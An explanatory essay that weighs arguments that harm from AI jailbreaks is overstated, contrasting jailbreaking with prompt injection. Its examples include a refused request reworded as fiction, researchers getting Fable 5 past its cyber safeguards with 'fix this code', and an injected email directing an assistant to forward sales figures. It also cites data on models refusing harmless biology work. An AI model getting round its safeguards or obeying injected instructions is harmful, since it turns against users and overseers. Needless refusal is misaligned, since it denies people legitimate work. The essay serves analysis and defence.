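# Arguments that the harm from AI jailbreaks is overstated

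## What is a jailbreak, and which attackers need one?

Companies that run AI chatbots try to stop them from helping with certain requests, such as how to make a nerve agent or break into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Users have been finding jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers have been patching them for about as long. Some people who know the technology well think jailbreaks get more attention than their harm warrants. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil), and the software developer Simon Willison. Others treat jailbreaks as serious security failures. The disagreement has practical consequences. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline over a reported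 jailbreak.

A harmless case has the same structure as the worrying ones. Suppose a school buys a homework assistant whose maker has instructed it never to write a pupil's essay. A pupil asks for an essay and the model refuses. The pupil then asks for a scene in which a character reads the essay aloud, and the model writes it. The model was able to write the essay all along, and the pupil only had to reword the request to get round the instruction.

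Developers can restrict what users get from a model in two ways. They can train or prompt the model itself to behave differently, for instance to refuse, which the sceptics call model alignment. Or they can add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Much of the argument depends on which of these a writer means.

"The harm from jailbreaks is overstated" can itself mean four different things:

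1. The output is embarrassing and not dangerous. A user who tricks a chatbot into an insult has cost its maker some dignity and nobody anything else.
2. The output adds little to what the attacker already had. The usual term here is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and non-AI tools already make possible.
3. The attackers who matter do not need a jailbreak, because they can train their own model or take an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, and remove its safeguards.
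4. The model is the wrong place for the defence. Money should go to downstream defence, meaning protection at the place where an attacker uses the output, such as an email scanner or a software patch.

Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. For example, the argument about where to put the defence could be right even if jailbreaks did enormous harm.

### From a successful attack to harm

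Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield an answer the graders count as forbidden. Even a rate of 90% does not by itself show how much harm jailbreaks cause, because a successful attempt adds harm only if other conditions are met. The answer must be good enough to use, and the attacker must have had no other source for it. The attacker must also complete any remaining steps, such as buying materials or luring a victim to a web page.

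The same jailbreak success rate can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try a jailbreak and 90% succeed. Half of those 900 get a usable answer, and 45 of these 450 people had no other source. If one in twenty of those 45 goes on to cause harm, there are about two cases. If none of the 450 had another source, there would be about 22 cases at the same success rate. This example does not show that the harm is small, and even two cases would be too many if they involved a pathogen. An attacker whom the model refuses can also try again, so a low success rate per attempt may protect less than it seems to.

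*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind a ranking by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, graded answers more strictly than most tests do. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of a prepared list of harmful elements. But the people who checked the graders were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. For technical requests, they asked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, so a detailed but wrong answer could pass. The team acknowledges that it did not assess accuracy or "ultimate uplift", meaning the measured gain in what people can do with a model compared with what they can do without it.

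The wrong answers that jailbroken models give may become less of a safeguard. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreaks made models less capable, an effect its discoverers called the "jailbreak tax", and newer work indicating that the tax disappears as models improve.

The remaining steps of an attack are harder to get past. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. One was a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that the attacker still has to plant the page where people will visit it, so finding the exploit is one step among several. Measuring how often attackers complete all the steps requires uplift trials and incident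 records, not attack success rates.

### The December 2023 essay

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar gave the fullest early statement of the sceptical case in December 2023, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They were responding to the worry that, because adversaries can bypass alignment, safety methods must be falling behind and drastic steps such as a pause in AI development are needed. They replied that people who worry about this misunderstand what alignment is for.

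The three authors argue that alignment is for preventing accidental harm. The main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Before RLHF, nobody would have released something like ChatGPT to the general public. The older GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it also repeated offensive stereotypes when given just the opening words of a joke about two Muslims. Meta launched Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. RLHF largely solved this problem, and jailbreaks do not bring it back, since nobody jailbreaks a chatbot by accident. The authors call it "silly" to hold the developer responsible when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting them. That seems right for output that is only embarrassing.

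Their boldest claim is that alignment is "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government that wants to find unknown software flaws can train its own model. A scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to remove the alignment from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of compliance. People had already published models altered in this way, and research suggested that customers could do the same to closed models. Banning new open-weight models would not help much, because the existing ones were already good enough for scams and disinformation. They conclude that society has to prepare for unaligned models and defend the likely targets, such as social media and software codebases. Narayanan and Kapoor extended this argument in a March 2024 essay.

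The remaining attackers are casual users, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. The authors think alignment is very useful against them, as one defence among several. Ordinary people use products and will not install and modify a model themselves, so the company behind the product can withhold settings that weaken alignment, scan for known attack strings and ban offenders. App stores could even require such monitoring. These defences are imperfect, but they are good enough against casual users.

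Narayanan and colleagues treat nasty text from a plain chatbot as a content moderation problem, like those on social media, rather than a software security problem. In software security, a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible, so a defence that works most of the time is a poor one. Single failures in content moderation usually do little harm, though they can add up, and moderators catch much of the bad material late. By the standard of content moderation, alignment is a big improvement, because an aligned model can recognise some harmful uses that its developers never thought of. If it fails, the company can still read logs and block users.

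The essay treats chatbots with access to personal data as a different case. If a model reads a user's email, an attacker can send a message containing instructions, and the model may carry them out. This is prompt injection, which Willison ranks as more serious than jailbreaking, and the essay agrees that alignment is a very dubious main defence against it. It adds that the comparison with content moderation may stop applying as AI systems gain autonomy. Its analysis does not cover classifier safeguards, in which a separate model does the filtering.

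Both caveats have become more important over time. The essay also covers only attackers who can build a first-rate model and attackers for whom a mediocre one is enough. It leaves out a criminal group that wants a first-rate hacking model but cannot build one. This omission hardly mattered in 2023, when no public model was very good at hacking, but it matters in 2026.

### Can attackers simply use another model?

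Attackers can use an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a closed one, if they will settle for capabilities some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

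The lag is longer in hacking, where it matters more. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that GLM-5.3 performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both measurements, so the lag may now be shorter.

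Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after they asked again a few times. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. The older abilities are not trivial either. The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues covered six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each, and worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker satisfied with those abilities gains nothing from jailbreaking a closed model.

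Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the open model's training to make it less useful to such people. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Removing the material works differently from a refusal, because a user cannot talk a model into a skill it never learned. But it gave little protection. The public still got a model far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test.

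An attacker can also switch to a closed model with weaker safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how easy this is. Its team assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, and tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. It counted a method as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five fields.

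| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more but work better against strong defences. The targets that "held" were therefore tested only against fixed attacks.

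FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that attackers will try different models, so everyone is only as safe as the weakest model available. A sceptic can use the same table to argue that a jailbreak of Claude matters little while jailbreaking Grok costs $58. Both readings are fair, but an attacker who moves from Claude to Grok still needs a jailbreak, even if it is a cheap one. The claim that attackers need no jailbreak holds for open-weight models, and all four models in the table are closed.

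Timm and colleagues credit the resistance of the two models that held to more than a year of work on layered defences, including the classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025. The 2023 essay by Narayanan and colleagues set aside this kind of safeguard. Their low opinion of alignment may well still be correct, but it no longer settles whether a closed model can keep determined people out. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was "fairly bearish" about such defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with him.

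### What a jailbreak of the best closed model is worth

A jailbreak is of almost no use for fraud, harassment or propaganda, because older models are good enough for those. It is useful for tasks that the best closed model can do but the best open-weight model cannot yet do.

Some of those tasks are large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship as recently as July, never did, and judging by the cyber figures above, an attacker with an open-weight model probably still couldn't. The test somewhat overstated the models' abilities, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra starting access. AISI had also switched off their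 cyber safeguards, so a real attacker would need a jailbreak that worked about as well as removing the safeguards entirely.

Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that even this matters much. In early October 2026 he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that caused great alarm about hacking in April, had leaked as an open-weight model. He judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He thought a leak would have sped things up without changing their nature. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". By the end of the month Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

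If he is right, a jailbreak lets an attacker do in June what anybody could do in December. That head start can still matter a lot. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders fix a weakness by December, a jailbreak that lets someone exploit it in June causes harm that would otherwise never have happened. If they don't, the jailbreak only brings the harm forward.

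Attackers can also easily lose this kind of access, because the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair the safeguard. A provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A criminal group could presumably find $14,000, but the money would not guarantee a jailbreak that lasted long enough to use. These lags are for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities, so they are not evidence of how long a jailbreak would stay useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

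## Can a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

A jailbreak can do harm only if the refusal it bypasses was worth having, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many refusals are not. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter in March 2024, they argue that a model usually cannot judge whether a request is harmful, because that depends on facts outside the prompt. An attacker leaves out the incriminating facts, so the developer must choose between a model that helps some attackers and one that turns away many honest users.

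Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the attacker never shows the model either one. So the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. An email scanner can detect phishing more easily because it can inspect the link and the attachment.

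They make the same argument about bioweapons. Information on making pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model could help with some of that work, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a developer would have to block all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Similarly, a propagandist could have a model summarise accurate news stories and then add misleading context, even if the model never wrote a falsehood. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times more to vaccine hesitancy than false information did.

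The email example is more convincing than the biology one. A request for an email about a deadline gives no clue to its purpose, whereas a question about growing a particular dangerous virus narrows down who might be asking. A developer also doesn't need to be sure of stopping every bioterrorist, since blocking most of the help a model would give them may be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They think models should refuse to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also make an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this in a footnote after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented, so the only way to block these images is to refuse all intimate images. Many developers accept that trade-off,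 and Narayanan and Kapoor think it worthwhile. But if a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when a model cannot tell good requests from bad, this inability does not settle whether the model should refuse. That depends on how the harm prevented compares with the legitimate uses blocked.

The essay ends with four recommendations:

1. Developers and others should put most defences against misuse outside the model.
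2. Anyone assessing a model should look at its marginal risk.
3. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Asking whether a model can be misused is pointless, because the answer is always yes.
4. Third parties should lead the red teaming. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model would discover a danger it could not fix, and would have to admit to releasing it anyway.

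AISI's simulated networks come close to what the last two recommendations call for.

### What follows for jailbreaks

None of this is directly about jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "potentially fixable." They describe misuse that requires no breach of the safeguards as a more fundamental concern. This implies that preventing every jailbreak would stop very little phishing, since an attacker can just ask for an email. That is a good reason to think jailbreaks get too much attention in discussions of fraud and propaganda, but it doesn't apply to subjects that a developer has blocked altogether. An attacker needs a jailbreak to get help with those, and the jailbreak may be harmful even if the block also annoyed many honest users.

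By 2025 the two authors had become more pessimistic about fixing the problem. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls the brittleness of refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable, because a model would need a great deal of information about the user to judge intent well, and giving it that access would violate basic cybersecurity principles. The evidence since then fits a position between their earlier and later views, in which developers seem able to make jailbreaks harder but not to eliminate them. FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though both models had protections beyond trained refusals. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

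The pair returned to misuse in 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that does not discuss jailbreaks. They argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind, and that governments should invest in resilience instead, for example by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws. They grant that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

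### When a crude filter is worth having

Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious requests and refuses 1% of innocent ones (these numbers are invented). A developer applies it first to requests to write emails and then to a narrow set of questions about one dangerous pathogen.

| | Email requests | Pathogen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious requests stopped | 90 | 90 |
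| Innocent requests refused | about 10,000 | 19 |
| Innocent refusals per malicious request stopped | about 111 | about 0.2 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. It is nearly useless for emails because so few of the email requests are malicious, and the ten phishers it misses can continue phishing. For the pathogen, it stops 90 dangerous requests while wrongly blocking only 19 scientists.

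The second column makes the filter look too good in two ways. Innocent questions about a pathogen look much more like malicious ones than ordinary emails do, so the filter would probably wrongly refuse more than 1% of them. If it refused half of the 1,900 innocent requests, it would turn away about 11 people for each malicious request it stopped. Real attackers are also surely rarer than one in twenty. With only one attacker among the 2,000 and a 1% rate of wrongful refusal, the filter would turn away about 22 innocent people for each attacker stopped. Both figures are still far better than 111, and stopping a pathogen request matters much more than stopping a phishing email.

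A jailbreak makes the bargain worse. It reduces the 90 and leaves the 19 alone, because honest scientists mostly won't bother with jailbreaks.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The pathogen column supports him. But Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed exceptions and written that defences must be "primarily" outside models, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how many kinds of misuse look like the pathogen column.

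Measurements of real models give some support to both. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts that keep the framing constant and vary only the level of biological risk, plus 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse. On Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* results page, nine models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. So the wording of a request often contains enough information to separate the plainly dangerous from the harmless, and some developers use that information far better than others.

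Harmful requests are harder to recognize when they are disguised. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that resembled real research but concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software around it, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Even the most cautious combination let through more than a third of the disguised hazards without a jailbreak, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

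Recognising a dangerous request is also a different skill from withstanding a jailbreak. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of needless refusals of the nine models, but Grok 4.5, from the same company, was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested.

### Filters outside the model

Classifier safeguards fall between model alignment and downstream defence. A developer can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the model it protects. But the classifier processes only what passes between the user and the model, so it cannot inspect the phishing page or the laboratory.

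Anthropic's first classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could evade them by scattering the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in a form that made sense only alongside the question. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads each answer together with the whole conversation. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities. The classifier improved because it had more context, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis, although that context was already in the conversation. To save compute, lightweight probes screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more of it.

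When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

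Anthropic blocked almost every biology question, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had described as the unacceptable consequence of building safety into models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did so because the model could give a weapon-maker abilities available nowhere else, and misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut the number of switches in biology by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Harmless and harmful research in these fields can involve the same work. The makers of the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, started from toxic components of snake venom.

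Better classifiers may not resolve cases like that, because the difference lies in who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers to dual-use requests, which are worded the same whether their purpose is harmless or harmful. Anthropic has since adopted a version of this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations. This arrangement illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's title. It also makes jailbreaks of Fable 5 more worrying, because only the safeguards separate what the public can use from what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

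### "Fix this code"

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". It refused. When they asked it instead to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested those patches, working by hand in several steps. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

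Most of these details come from Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic had given her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because "fix this code" is a defensive request and defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. Kahn (2026) explains the opposing worry in *‘Fix this code’*. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws.

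Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis for the controls and calls this a significant new use of the law.

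Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Politics may have played a part. Kahn writes that an unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat".

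The reported reasoning leaves out what an adversary would have gained. Anthropic reran the tests on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but about 100 security professionals made the same point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. They wrote that Anthropic's best models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that taking them away hurt defenders. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what the researchers found.

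The government had a better argument than the one officials reportedly used. Anthropic says Mythos 5 surpasses all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who heard of a bypass three days after launch could not know how far it went, and AISI's early progress suggested that a deeper one was possible. A few days' pause to find out would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order without stated reasons. The Fable order arguably fit the definition of an "extraordinary" intervention that Kapoor and Narayanan had just set out: one that acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and goes around the normal process of government.

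The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* adds that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and to report malicious use.

The new classifier shows that Anthropic could block the technique, which Moussouris had doubted, but not that it could do so without hurting defenders. The company admits that the classifier flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier also added very little security, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just found able to spot the same flaws. An attacker who types "fix this code" therefore still gets much the same help, while programmers whose ordinary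 work is flagged lose the better model they were paying for.

Anthropic considers the episode a minor jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within that margin. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. "Fix this code" would score high on ease of discovery and low on the first two criteria. Such a scale suits a company that wants its jailbreaks judged minor, but it is right to start with what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

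A few months later Anthropic partly reversed the position it had defended in June. It now lets Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this and other changes mean that the cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Anthropic's policy now largely matches Moussouris's view of what defenders need. But the company still sends requests for exploits and for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, to a weaker model. Because a penetration tester and a criminal can type the same request, Anthropic relies on verifying the tester.

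## Is prompt injection a more serious problem than jailbreaking?

In the cases so far, the user wanted the forbidden answer. Simon Willison worries more about attacks in which the user is the victim. He coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and so many people came to use it to mean jailbreaking that he wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) to distinguish the two.

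Willison defines jailbreaking as attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model. It works because the application joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt, and Willison only calls an attack prompt injection if this has happened.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a visitor types a customer's name, and the site pastes it into a ready-made SQL command to look up that customer. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may return every customer's record. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to do that with a language model, which receives the developer's instructions,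 the user's request and any web page or email as one stream of text.

### Who gets hurt

Willison thinks the usual result of a jailbreak is a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and posts a picture of it. The worst case, which he called theoretical, is that the model helps someone commit a crime they could not have committed without it, such as making and using napalm. In March 2024 he didn't think he had heard of a real example, and he noted that motivated criminals have plenty of other sources.

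His main example of prompt injection is an assistant that can search, read and send its owner's email. The owner might ask it to find a flight number and forward it to their partner. But a stranger can email the owner instructions for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address. If the assistant follows them, the stranger gets the figures through no fault of the owner. The damage depends on what the application can access. A user who injects instructions into a translation app might make it talk like a pirate, which harms nobody.

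The sceptics' arguments about jailbreaks mostly don't apply to prompt injection. Someone who wants a napalm recipe can look elsewhere, but a company's sales figures may exist only in its own files. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't help an attacker get them either, because the attacker has to fool the assistant the victim uses.

Willison's definitions don't fully match this ranking. By his test, the pupil who got an essay out of the homework assistant was arguably doing prompt injection, since the pupil's text was combined with the maker's instruction not to write essays. Willison acknowledges this overlap, because many chat products keep some safety rules in a prompt and users can sometimes jailbreak them by prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in a way that fits the harms better. In a jailbreak the user works against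 the intentions of the model's designer, and in a prompt injection an outsider works against the intentions of the user.

Willison also uses the lack of real cases somewhat unevenly. He counted it against worries about jailbreaks, but prompt injection had not caused a great disaster either. "We've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this," he told *The Economist* in September 2025. There was, however, a long list of working demonstrations of prompt injection against commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. These demonstrations are better evidence of danger than a jailbroken answer because they already include the theft.

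Some of the 2026 cases closely resemble his example. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the email product Superhuman, since fixed, that let one malicious email make Superhuman's AI send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker. In another case, a researcher showed that the title of a public bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted reports for the coding tool Cline, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline's developers were slow to act on the warning, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. It only installed another AI agent, but the attacker could have made it do something much worse.

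### Why 99% is a failing grade

Willison often says that a defence that works 99% of the time fails in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If an attacker sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose AI assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it, about 100 assistants will leak something. Narayanan and Kapoor judge chatbots by the standard of content moderation, which is far less strict.

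His practical advice is therefore to limit what a successful attack can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

The email assistant has all three. Since no filter is fully reliable, it is safer to remove one of the three, and the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting launched in June 2026 that restricts outgoing network requests. A malicious instruction can still mislead the model, but getting data to the attacker is much harder. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences outside the model.

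Filters have improved a great deal, though. In a test that Anthropic published in May 2025, 11% of prompt injections still succeeded against Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards on. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts against three newer Claude models running in "auto mode", where a classifier checks the agent's actions, and none succeeded. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by email, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

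Willison accepts that the companies' training seems to be making these attacks much harder. He still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, which seems sensible. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and a determined attacker would not stick to the tested scenarios. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. It relied on a malicious download instead of planted instructions, so it was not strictly prompt injection, but it would harm the user just as much.

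The 99% rule also applies to some jailbreaks, because one good answer about a pathogen might be enough to cause harm. Willison doesn't dismiss this. Anthropic tested its classifiers by asking people for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Willison complained in February 2025 that this target was too narrow, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps.

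### Does the name matter?

Several standards bodies group the two attacks together. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, covered jailbreaks under prompt injection in its guide to attacks on AI, which Willison called a misclassification. According to Pillar Security, an AI security company, two other widely used catalogues also class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, one from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, and one from the research organisation MITRE. The reasoning is that both attacks manipulate a model with specially written input, and one category is simpler than two. Pillar Security thinks a single category can hide differences that matter when a company chooses its defences.

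Willison argues that developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking will often ignore it, because they don't see why it should be their problem if a model embarrasses its maker by giving out a napalm recipe. They may also buy the wrong product, such as a filter trained on jailbreaks. That filter might stop a user who asks for napalm instructions in the style of a grandmother's bedtime story but let through the email about the sales figures, because nothing in the email is forbidden in itself and the assistant's owner could legitimately make the same request.

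He also thinks the argument over censorship is a distraction, because even people who want a model to answer anything don't want it sending their password reset emails to a stranger. Safety filters can block innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a process on a server, and some people who want models without them dismiss prompt injection as part of the same argument.

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the AI hacking competition HackAPrompt, used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), he wrote that a conversation on X with Willison and others had completely changed his mind. He accepted the definitions but not the view that prompt injection is more serious. In a later version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he says that both attacks can generally cause the same harms, and gives hate speech and bomb-making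 instructions as examples. That is true of a plain chatbot, but it omits harms such as stolen email.

NIST has since changed its scheme. The March 2025 edition (NIST, 2025) uses "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's main user, including jailbreaks and attempts to override a developer's instructions. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone who plants text in a web page or document that the model will read. This answers part of Willison's complaint and makes it easier to see who is attacking.

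### One weakness behind both

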